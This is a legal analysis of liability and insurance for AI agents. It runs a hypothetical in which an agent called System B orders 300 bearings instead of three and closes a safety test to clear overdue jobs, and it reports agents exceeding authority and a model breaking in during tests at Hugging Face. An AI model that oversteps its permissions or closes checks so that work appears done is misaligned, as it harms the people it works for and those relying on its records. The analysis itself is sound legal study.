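The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. A contract does not lose its legal force solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

This condition is easy to apply to a traditional stock program. If someone at the plant has set the program to buy ten filters whenever fewer than five remain, the plant clearly chose the purchase in advance. Nobody chose System B's order for 300 bearings, but the plant would have only a weak argument that the order was not its own act, because it gave the agent an account for buying bearings and the supplier could not see how the software arrived at the number.

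Under the Uniform Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction, if the software gave no chance to correct the error and the individual reports it promptly. The plant cannot use this rule because it is a business and its own software made the error.

### Whether the plant must pay for the bearings

In the product liability example, an update turned off System B's spending limits, and the agent ordered 300 made-to-order bearings for €180,000 when a planner had asked for three. The plant has no product liability claim for that loss. Under American law, it probably also has to pay the supplier, unless the supplier knew or should have known that the order was a mistake.

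The plant's earlier orders would be important evidence. If the plant has never bought more than five of these bearings at a time, an order for 300 should probably make a salesperson suspicious. But the order may have gone straight into the supplier's software without anyone reading it. The plant's position would be worse if a salesperson had asked, "Do you really want 300?" and the agent had confirmed it.

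The Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* shows how judges may treat trades made by software on both sides. In 2017, after a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and in 2020 most of the judges on Singapore's Court of Appeal sided with B2C2. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. This reasoning is harder to apply to System B, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced the order.

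German law may also let the plant cancel the contract. A party that made certain kinds of error in declaring its intention can cancel if it acts promptly, but it must compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract. It is unclear whether an AI agent getting the quantity wrong counts as such an error.

How much the plant owes also depends on how soon it notices the mistake. Suppose the supplier makes a profit of €120 on each €600 bearing. If the plant cancels the extra 297 before production starts, the supplier has lost about €35,640 in profit. Once the supplier has made bearings that nobody else will buy, it can demand the full €178,200. A buyer who read the order confirmation the same afternoon could save the plant more than €140,000.

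The best protection is to tell suppliers about the limit. The plant could agree with each one that no order above €500 is valid until a named buyer confirms it. The supplier could not then reasonably treat the €180,000 order as final, even if the spending program had failed.

### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman had no such arrangement when his agent agreed to the 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos while he slept. The dispute ended with him paying a smaller sum to attend, but that does not establish that he was liable, because no court ruled on whether he owed the money.

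Yao considers the search for access authorised and the sponsorship unauthorised, but concedes that the ordinary language of authority can support either view. Someone who permits broad outreach may be thinking only of meetings. For Yao, the key question is whether the user and the agent had agreed on a major payment as a way to reach the goal, or whether the agent chose it without asking.

That test is fair to the user but difficult for the businessman, who could not see the user's instructions. Under the usual rules on apparent authority, the outcome would depend on what Heyneman had led him to believe. An e-mail account in Heyneman's name suggests permission to arrange meetings, but it is much weaker evidence of permission to spend 24,000 francs, and a careful seller would have asked for a signature. An order for bearings from a factory's purchasing account is much more ordinary, so the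 plant would find it harder to argue that the order wasn't binding.

### Workday as the employer's legal agent

A company that supplies AI can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, U.S. District Judge Rita Lin dismissed some of his claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* and let others continue.

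According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates and moving them forward. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, explains that being an agent could make a vendor directly liable under three federal laws against discrimination. The US agency that enforces those laws had filed a brief supporting this view.

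The case has not established that the tools discriminated. In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law go ahead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She found that the claims had enough of a connection to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from there.

One objection is that a principal normally controls its legal agent, while an employer has little control over how Workday's software works. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that "agent" in the federal law has its ordinary common-law meaning, and that Lin's 2024 reasoning already provides an answer to this objection.

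The ruling interprets the word "agent" in discrimination laws, so it would not make System B's integrator liable for a wrong bearing. The ruling would matter more if the AI agent ranked technicians and decided who got the best-paid repairs. A technician who suspected age discrimination might then be able to sue the integrator as well as the plant, particularly if the integrator ran the ranking as a service.

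### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The rule would apply to the plant, the integrator and the model's developer.

Legislators acted before the excuse had ever worked. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant using it successfully and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. (The analysis quotes a BBC article that presents "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words, but they were Rivers's summary of its position.)

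The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to who or what caused the harm. An amendment in September 2025 addressed this. A defendant can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, use any other defence, and show that someone else was partly at fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

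The agent's autonomy can therefore still come up in court, but only as part of another argument. If a visiting technician sued the plant over a false message about power, the plant could not use the defense that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the message, or that the integrator caused it by removing the fixed templates. The technician would still have to prove that the plant was careless, because AB 316 does not create a new duty or make anyone strictly liable.

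AB 316 also does not settle how a court should divide the loss. A jury might find the plant 20 per cent at fault, the integrator 50 per cent and the developer 30 per cent, but the law would not help it choose those figures. Yao makes the same point about the law's limits, though he welcomes the law as a rejection of the idea that an autonomous system breaks the chain of human accountability.

### Access to other companies' websites

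A user's permission may not be enough for an agent to do business on someone else's website. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. The agent had logged in to users' Amazon accounts, at their request, to find and buy products. The court found that the agent also needed Amazon's authorisation, which it did not have. The main law at issue was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking.

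Perplexity's case was before an appeals court in June. Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers point out that, if the ruling stands, websites could block outside agents even when customers want to use them. That could protect the websites' advertising income but limit customers' choices. But a website has a fair interest in knowing whether a person or a program is using an account, especially if it has to deal with mistaken orders.

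The plant should therefore check each supplier's terms before it gives System B a login. A supplier that forbids agents could close the plant's account or claim for breach of its terms. The injunction concerns access and does not decide whether a mistaken purchase is binding.

### How contracts move losses to users

Banks have written into their terms who bears losses. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* define an AI agent as software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for someone. The terms require an agent to identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is an AI. Anyone who uses an agent is responsible for errors in how it interprets or carries out instructions, even if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it".

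Under the ordinary rules on authority, a principal may escape a contract if its legal agent had no actual or apparent authority to make it. JPMorgan's clause prevents customers from making this argument about AI agents. If a customer tells an agent to pay a €50 bill and it pays €5,000, the customer is still responsible under the terms.

The bank also tries to keep many agents out. On 13 October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it would not allow "just any outside agent" into its systems (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). A spokesperson said the bank blocks agents that use customers' login details but supports data sharing through approved services.

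Other large banks have taken similar positions. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that Wells Fargo introduced terms on 24 November that make customers responsible for their agents' actions, including mistakes. Citi and Bank of America have warned customers that they could be liable, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

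These clauses have limits. JPMorgan's terms preserve the bank's duties to clients under applicable law. A bank's contract also cannot remove consumers' protection under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits their losses from unauthorised electronic payments, generally to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days.

But the protection may not apply. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) argues that consumers may be liable when they give a card or login to another person who then makes payments they did not intend, and it suggests that the same could be true of AI agents. A consumer could object that an agent is software, not a "person". The bank might answer that the consumer made the payment, using the agent as a tool. CBA represents banks and so has an interest in this reading, but the reading is plausible.

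The plant has even less protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only consumers. For business accounts, JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) makes the bank's record of a customer's instructions binding unless it contains an obvious error. If System B sent an instruction to pay €180,000, the bank's record of it would be correct, and the plant would have to pursue the supplier or the integrator instead.

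Technical limits can make such disputes less likely. Hong describes how the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. The assistants could not make payments or withdraw money, and users had to approve every trade, though they could still approve a bad one.

Contracts between businesses and their AI vendors can also divide losses, but Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers note that these terms do not bind consumers or regulators. They add that courts may look closely at a company that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled.

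### Whether the deployer is the right party to pay

One argument for making the deployer pay is that it chose to use the system and has some control over it. A plant that lets an AI agent order parts benefits from the saving and can limit the agent's spending or switch it off. The plant is also likely to be the only company an outsider can identify. A supplier with an unpaid bill can see the plant's name on the order but may not know which developer trained the model.

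In 2024, New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners wrong legal advice, including that they could take a share of their workers' tips. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Harvard researchers to make the organisation behind a low-risk system like this one responsible for fixing its mistakes and compensating people it harms. City officials didn't write the false answers, but the city chose to offer legal guidance through a chatbot and could have taken it offline.

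However, the deployer cannot inspect or retrain the model. If deployers always pay, developers have less reason to prevent mistakes that only they can fix. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees important gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

Suppose a model repeatedly confuses similar part numbers, and the errors cost each of 1,000 plants €2,000 a year, or €2 million in total. The developer could fix the problem for €500,000. No single plant would pay that much to save €2,000 a year, and the plants may not know about one another. The developer might fix it to keep its customers, but only if the customers can tell that a rival's model makes fewer of these mistakes.

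It makes sense to let an outsider claim from the deployer first, without having to work out what went wrong inside the agent. The deployer should then be able to recover the money from the integrator or developer if either caused the mistake. The deployer would still pay for harm caused by limits it set carelessly on the agent, but not for the others' errors.

At present, the plant's chance of recovering that money depends largely on its contract with the integrator. The integrator's update turned off the spending limits, so the plant has a strong argument that the integrator should pay for the bearings. But if the contract limits the integrator's liability to one year's fees, or €30,000, the plant will still lose €148,200 of what it spent on the 297 bearings it did not need.

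## Proposed liability and insurance rules for AI agents

Existing law deals badly with two of System B's mistakes. The plant has no product liability claim for its €180,000 order of useless bearings. The arm injured an operator's hand after System B made a false safety record, and the operator has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the injury, both of which are disputed. Several proposals would change who pays in such cases, what the injured party has to prove, and which losses can be compensated.

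### Strict liability for developers

Some proposals would extend strict liability to the developers of AI models. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule for tigers, whose owners in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes, even if they took precautions. The law professor Gabriel Weil also puts frontier AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals, according to Tech Policy Press.

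American courts already apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that they should treat advanced AI similarly because no precaution can eliminate all of its risk to digital infrastructure. Under the usual American test, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The most capable models could meet both conditions, the second because only a few companies train them. An AI purchasing agent probably meets neither, since many businesses use such agents and simple limits on permissions remove most of the physical danger.

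The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that applies strict liability only to catastrophes. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the harm must reach one of four thresholds, either in one event or over twelve months:

- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

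The bill excludes narrow, single-task tools, so it would not affect System A. It also would not apply to either of System B's mistakes, which are far too small. Even 6,000 orders like the plant's, together worth more than €1 billion, would probably not count, because wasted money is not property damage.

A broader rule without thresholds could help the injured operator, who would no longer have to show that the developer was careless. But the operator would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, and the developer would blame the technician's forgotten wire and the integrator's choice of permissions.

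Some lawyers think negligence law can do more than its critics expect. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from that without examining the software. It may do the same when an agent orders 300 bearings after a planner asked for three. Fault is harder to infer from the false safety record, because a defendant can argue that the technician's note was ambiguous. Lior would usually hold the developer mainly responsible, with a share for companies that host or deploy the model if their choices contributed to the harm.

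### Objective standards and the employer's rule

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply to a language model. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School propose that courts judge an AI agent's behaviour by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and companies behind the agent responsible. Under this standard, a business could not lower its duty of care by replacing a person with software.

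A reasonable buyer would not change an order for three bearings to 300. A reasonable planner who read "test after lunch" would probably have left the light-curtain test open. System B therefore falls below the standard in both cases, and nobody has to explain how the model works to show this. But the standard does not determine which company pays, and it does not remove the limits on claims for lost money.

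Vicarious liability would hold a company responsible for harm caused by its AI agents, much as an employer is responsible for harm caused by its employees. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) sets out the argument for this without fully endorsing it. An employer generally cannot escape liability by blaming an employee's independent decision, so it should not be able to escape liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy. Otherwise, companies would have a legal incentive to replace workers with agents.

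The effect on a trial could be large. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares to get 64 per cent, which exceeded the state's 60 per cent threshold, above which one defendant can owe the whole award.

This rule would work well for a visiting technician whom System B wrongly told that a robot cell had no power. The technician could claim from the plant as if a human planner had sent the message. The rule would help the plant's own operator less, since the operator would normally still be limited to workers' compensation. The plant would also bear the cost of the bearings, since it is the "employer" that placed the order.

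As with any rule that makes the deployer pay first, the plant would need a way to recover money from the integrator or developer when one of them caused the mistake.

### Fault according to who planned the step

Yao's framework, from June 2026, starts with the specific step that caused the harm. A court would use the agent's logs to answer four questions:

- Did a person give the agent a goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
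- Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible or legally binding, without asking for confirmation?

The answers show what kind of relationship the person and the agent had at that moment, and Yao matches each kind with an existing legal rule.

| What happened | Nearest human equivalent | Who mainly pays |
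|---|---|---|
| A person directed every step | Using a tool | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| A person set the goal and the agent chose the means | Hiring an independent contractor | Whoever gave the agent risky powers without limits |
| The agent gave advice and a person acted on it | Relying on a consultant | The developer if the agent hid its uncertainty; the person if they ignored clear warnings |
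| The agent replaced the person's goal with another | An employee who leaves work on a private errand | The developer, under strict liability |

The planner's goal was to buy three bearings, and the logs connect that goal to the €180,000 order. The agent chose the means and committed the plant to the payment without confirmation. The integrator would bear most of the fault because its update had turned off the spending limits. The plant would still need a legal claim that covers lost money.

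The false safety record belongs in the same row. A planner asked the agent to clear overdue jobs, and the agent closed the test to do so. The integrator had given it permission to close safety checks without requiring anyone to confirm. If the logs showed instead that nobody had asked, and that the agent had started closing tests to shorten its own list, Yao would treat this as a new goal and make the developer pay.

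A badly chosen means will often be hard to distinguish from a new goal. System B may have been trying to get the overdue work done, or only to empty the list. The integrator's lawyers would argue that it had adopted a new goal, and the developer's lawyers that it had chosen a bad means, because the answer determines which of them pays.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which judges an agent's design rather than each output. The agent must ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court could hold missing logs against the company that controlled the logging, so an integrator would no longer gain from keeping poor records. Nobody has tested the framework against real verdicts, and Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking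 through the confirmations.

### How mock jurors divided the blame

In the United States, a jury may have to divide fault between the parties, and jurors may want to blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in November 2026, having registered their predictions in advance. They asked 199 people in the United States, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, to each judge two of four invented accidents. In one accident, an AI system deleted business data from a server whose manager had ignored two e-mails recommending backups. The others involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

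Participants divided the fault three times:

1. They split 100 per cent between the victim, the company that supplied the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and split the fault again between the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into money, then did the split once more while a calculator displayed what each party would pay or receive.

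In the first round, 69 (36 per cent) of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both accidents blamed the AI system at least once. Participants blamed the AI more often when the supplier had helped cause the harm. The AI got some of the blame in 37 per cent of judgments about the deleted data, but in under 10 per cent of those about the weight-loss plan.

One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the supplier, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, without the AI as an option, the same participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the supplier and 45 to the user. The supplier's share fell even though the participant could no longer assign any blame to its product. If the victim had lost €200,000 and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of fault, the change would cost the victim €30,000.

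Compared with a baseline in which the supplier takes on all of the AI's share of blame, participants moved some of that share to the victim or user in 71 of 97 judgments (73 per cent). But a participant who scaled up the other three shares in proportion would also produce this result. Allowing for proportional scaling, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27 per cent), which is better evidence that people actually shift blame towards victims and users.

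The third round tested whether jurors would change their findings to produce a particular payment. In some states, for example, a victim who is at least 50 per cent at fault gets nothing. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed such a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent and gave nearly the same reasons as before. Across all the rules, the share of judgments on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 7.6).

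Nguyen and colleagues conclude that careless suppliers and users of generative AI should each be liable for the full award, so that a victim can collect from whichever has money. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some toxic spills. This proposal would help victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not in cases like the 23 judgments in which blame shifted only to the victim.

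These participants each read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The results on shifting blame also come from fewer than 100 judgments. Even so, the results are a reason to tell jurors clearly who is responsible for an AI system before they divide fault.

### Liability limits in return for safety measures

Other proposals would reduce a company's liability if it follows safety rules. The original version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, offered developers certified by an approved private body a legal defence against some injury claims. A related idea is to cap what a certified company can owe. In exchange for a predictable maximum cost, the company would protect the public with safety measures it might otherwise have skipped.

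Illinois's SB 3444 would shield AI developers from some liability without requiring a certificate. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would not be liable for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, if it showed that it did not act intentionally or recklessly and that it had published safety and transparency reports. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill and Anthropic opposes it. An Anthropic representative called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

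The Illinois bill and the Future of Life Institute's bill set similar thresholds but have opposite effects. A merely careless developer whose model caused 100 deaths would be fully liable under one bill and not liable at all under the other.

The case for a liability cap depends on how well the certificate that grants it ensures safety. Suppose System B's integrator holds a certificate that limits each claim to €50,000. The operator with a crushed hand and €200,000 in losses would be €150,000 short unless a fund made up the difference. If the auditor had examined only the integrator's written policies, the operator would have borne that loss even though certification had done very little to improve safety. A cap would be easier to justify if the auditor had tested the agent's permissions and the certificate lapsed whenever the integrator changed them.

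Here is how the proposals would apply to System B's two mistakes.

| Proposal | What the claimant must prove | €180,000 order | False safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for catastrophes | A covered model caused catastrophic harm | Not covered | Not covered |
| Strict liability without thresholds | The model caused the harm | Probably not covered, because only money was lost | Developer pays if the operator proves the cause |
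| Objective standards | The agent behaved less carefully than a reasonable person | Standard broken, but limits on claims for lost money remain | Integrator probably pays |
| Employer-style liability | The agent did wrong while working for the plant | Plant keeps the loss | Workers' compensation pays; an outsider could sue the plant |
| Yao's framework | Whose plan the harmful step belonged to | Integrator mainly at fault | Integrator mainly at fault |
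| Cap for certified firms | The same as now | Plant keeps any loss above the cap | Operator keeps any loss above the cap, unless a fund pays |

The plant could not rely on any of these reforms to recover its €180,000, so its contract with the integrator would probably still matter more.

### Europe's abandoned AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault, since the directive did not include strict liability, but it would have made the rest of their case easier to prove.

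Under the proposed rules, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The court could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output if the claimant proved a relevant fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output led to the harm. For a system that was not high-risk, this presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

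System B is probably not high-risk, in which case the operator could not have used the disclosure rule. The presumption might have helped the operator link the integrator's careless choice of permissions to the false entry. But the operator would still have had to prove that the missing reminder led to the injury, which is harder. The proposal would have done little for the plant's claim over its bearings, because it left each country to decide whether lost money counts as damage.

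The revised Product Liability Directive now gives injured people similar help with evidence against manufacturers. The abandoned proposal would also have covered claims against businesses that use AI, and claims brought by companies.

The Commission decided in February 2025 to withdraw the proposal because stakeholders disagreed and there were calls for simpler digital rules, according to Sasdelli in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Axel Voss, the German centre-right politician who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, told Euronews (2025) that the result would be a "fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems". The technology industry replied that the new product liability rules already covered the subject, according to another Euronews report (2025).

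Some supporters had wanted a stronger law from the start. A September 2024 study, described in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, recommended covering general-purpose AI and combining fault with strict liability. It also favoured a regulation on software in general. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would avoid the delays and differences that now affect the Product Liability Directive. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) also called for a regulation. In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, one of Voss's staff accepted that companies would probably need insurance, but pointed out that 85 per cent of products and services on the EU market already have it.

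### The October 2026 debate

The break-in at Hugging Face revived the debate over AI liability rules. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about these rules in the European Parliament. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal of the liability directive "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

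Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. But politicians within the same political group disagree. Risto Uuk lists Voss, who belongs to Kokalari's group, among the politicians who see gaps in the law.

The AI Act does little to address this complaint. It requires companies to reduce risks and report incidents, and authorities can fine them, but it does not give victims a right to compensation. A company in Hugging Face's position probably can't claim under the Product Liability Directive either, because it is a business and the harm occurred during a test. Van Sparrentak's proposal is aimed at harm that occurs during tests, but a new act would also have to let companies claim compensation.

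OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc, citing Politico, only outlines it, so it is unclear what a victim would have to prove or whether liability would be capped. The framework seems to take a different approach from the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a plan dated 21 October, calls on governments to make developers, hosting services, deployers and users secure the systems they control. Such duties could prevent some attacks, but they would not by themselves compensate victims.

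Courts may address some of these questions before legislators do. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that the law on liability for autonomous AI is unsettled.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Supporters of strict liability argue that developers will take more care if they have to pay for all the harm they cause. This works only if they can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €50 billion in harm. The expected harm is:

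€50 billion ÷ 10,000 = €5 million a year

A developer with €10 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is:

€10 billion ÷ 10,000 = €1 million a year

The other €4 million falls on the victims or the public. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk at a cost of €2 million a year. It would be worth buying, because it would reduce the expected harm by €2.5 million. But it would save the developer only €0.5 million, so a developer that considered only its own liability would not buy it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" for the part of the harm it cannot pay for.

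The gap is smaller for a very large company, and reputation or regulation may make a developer careful anyway. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an assumption. But the calculation shows why strict liability alone may be least effective at preventing the worst harms.

**Compulsory insurance** would increase the money available to cover a loss. If the law required €40 billion of cover, the insurer and the developer together would bear the whole €50 billion. The precaution would then save them €2.5 million, and the insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that adopted it. With only €20 billion of cover, the saving would be €1.5 million, which is still less than the precaution costs. However, Tsalidis (2026) argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that a single failure could be too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. That is a good reason to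 hold developers responsible, but it also makes it doubtful that they could buy enough insurance.

**Punitive damages for near misses** are Weil's answer to harm that nobody can insure. He proposed them in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. A court would make the developer pay extra after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, even if the developer had not been reckless. Suppose such accidents happen once in 100 years and cause €10 million in damage. To add the missing €4 million a year to the developer's expected costs, the court would have to charge:

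€4 million × 100 = €400 million

The developer could pay this, and would now have a reason to buy the precaution if it also made the smaller accidents rarer.

But the award is 40 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, so Weil's proposal might need new law. A judge would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. A developer that could lose €400 million over a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, and the victims may not notice it, as in two of Anthropic's three test incidents. Near-miss damages would therefore also require compulsory reporting. The White House took a step towards this in October 2026, when it ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents of this kind immediately, according to Kahn.

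Public funds for harm caused by AI agents could follow the nuclear industry's model. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear plant buys private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any costs above that.

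If five AI developers each promised to pay €10 billion after a disaster, they could together cover the €50 billion in the example. Each would also have a reason to care about the others' safety. But careful developers would pay for a careless one's mistake, and the public would bear any cost above the combined cap. Such a fund is better at compensating victims than at making developers careful, unless contributions depend on how safely each company works.

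### Objections to stricter liability

Stricter liability could discourage useful development. One of three drawbacks Kahn mentions is that strict liability would curtail open-source AI. The best argument for this is probably that developers who give their models away can't pass on the expected cost of accidents. A company that sells a model can add that cost to its price, and customers who benefit enough will still buy.

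Kahn also notes that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by an integrator's product may prefer to build the purchasing agent itself. That would put the knowledge and the responsibility in one company, which could be safer, but plants would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

Strict liability may also not work, because victims would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove what caused the harm. That is difficult when several developers' models could have caused it. Even Hugging Face, which had detailed logs, could not tell from them whose model had broken in, and a victim without good logs might never find out. Rules on logging and disclosure could therefore matter as much to victims as the standard of liability.

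These objections are weaker for System A. The law has long combined strict product liability with compulsory insurance for workplace injuries, and makers kept selling robots. But robot accidents leave physical evidence, usually injure one person at a time, and cost amounts that ordinary insurers can pay.

### Why robot cells are easier to insure

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often customers will have losses and how much each will cost. For robot cells, insurers have decades of claims to work from. The 1,076 Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues studied are the kind of record an insurer needs, because they include both the cause and the cost of injuries.

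Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 cells like System A and, based on past claims, expects 20 injuries a year at an average of €100,000 each. The expected cost is €2 million a year, or €200 per cell. Because a worn brake in one factory does not affect another factory's brakes, the number of injuries will usually stay between about 11 and 29 a year. The insurer can charge a little more than €200 per cell and be fairly confident of having enough money to pay the claims.

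Agents lack such a history, and a new model can make last year's record obsolete. They can also fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 plants, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing €180,000 on a mistaken order.

| | Separate failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in a year | 10 plants, or €1.8 million | 10 plants, or €1.8 million |
| What happens in a typical year | About 10 plants have a loss | No plant has a loss |
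| What happens in a very bad year | About 20 plants have a loss | All 1,000 plants have a loss |
| Money the insurer needs available | About €3.6 million | €180 million |
| Approximate premium per plant | €2,100 | €16,200 |

The premiums assume that keeping money available costs the insurer 8 per cent a year. The expected loss is the same in both columns, but the risk of a bad update to a model that all the plants use makes the insurance almost eight times as expensive. Real agents will be between the two columns, since plants give them different tools and limits.

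Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point to the *Financial Times* in November 2025. He thought insurers could cope with a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not with one AI provider's mistake causing 10,000 losses at once. An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many customers it covers who use the same model, or by capping its total payout for any one failure. Separate spending limits, such as the bank's limit on the payment card, also help.

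### Exclusions and agent policies in 2026

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

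Such an exclusion could oddly make the plant's coverage for the same injury depend on whether AI was involved. The plant's general policy pays if System A's arm injures a visitor because of a worn brake. But if the arm injures the same visitor after System B closed a safety check, the insurer may argue that the injury arose from AI, and the plant would reply that a forgotten wire caused the injury. An injured operator would still get workers' compensation.

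Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026, as Yao notes. Munich Re has insured promises about AI performance since 2018. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it.

These products cover different losses, and the plant would have to check which it needs. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people, so it would normally not cover bearings the plant itself ordered. A policy that guarantees System B's error rate might pay for some wrong parts beyond that rate. But if it guaranteed at most 50 serious errors a year, a single €180,000 mistake would not trigger a payout. The plant's best chance of recovering that money is a claim against the integrator, if the integrator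 has professional liability insurance with no AI exclusion and its contract allows a claim that large.

Yao suggests that insurers could use an agent's logs and safeguards to set premiums, with lower prices for agents that ask before high-risk actions. Safeguards are a sensible basis for premiums because an insurer can check a spending limit far more easily than it can predict what a model will do. This approach also guards against fully insured plants becoming careless, since an insurer could refuse to pay for a mistaken order if the plant itself had switched off the spending limit, just as it might if a factory had removed the fence around a robot.
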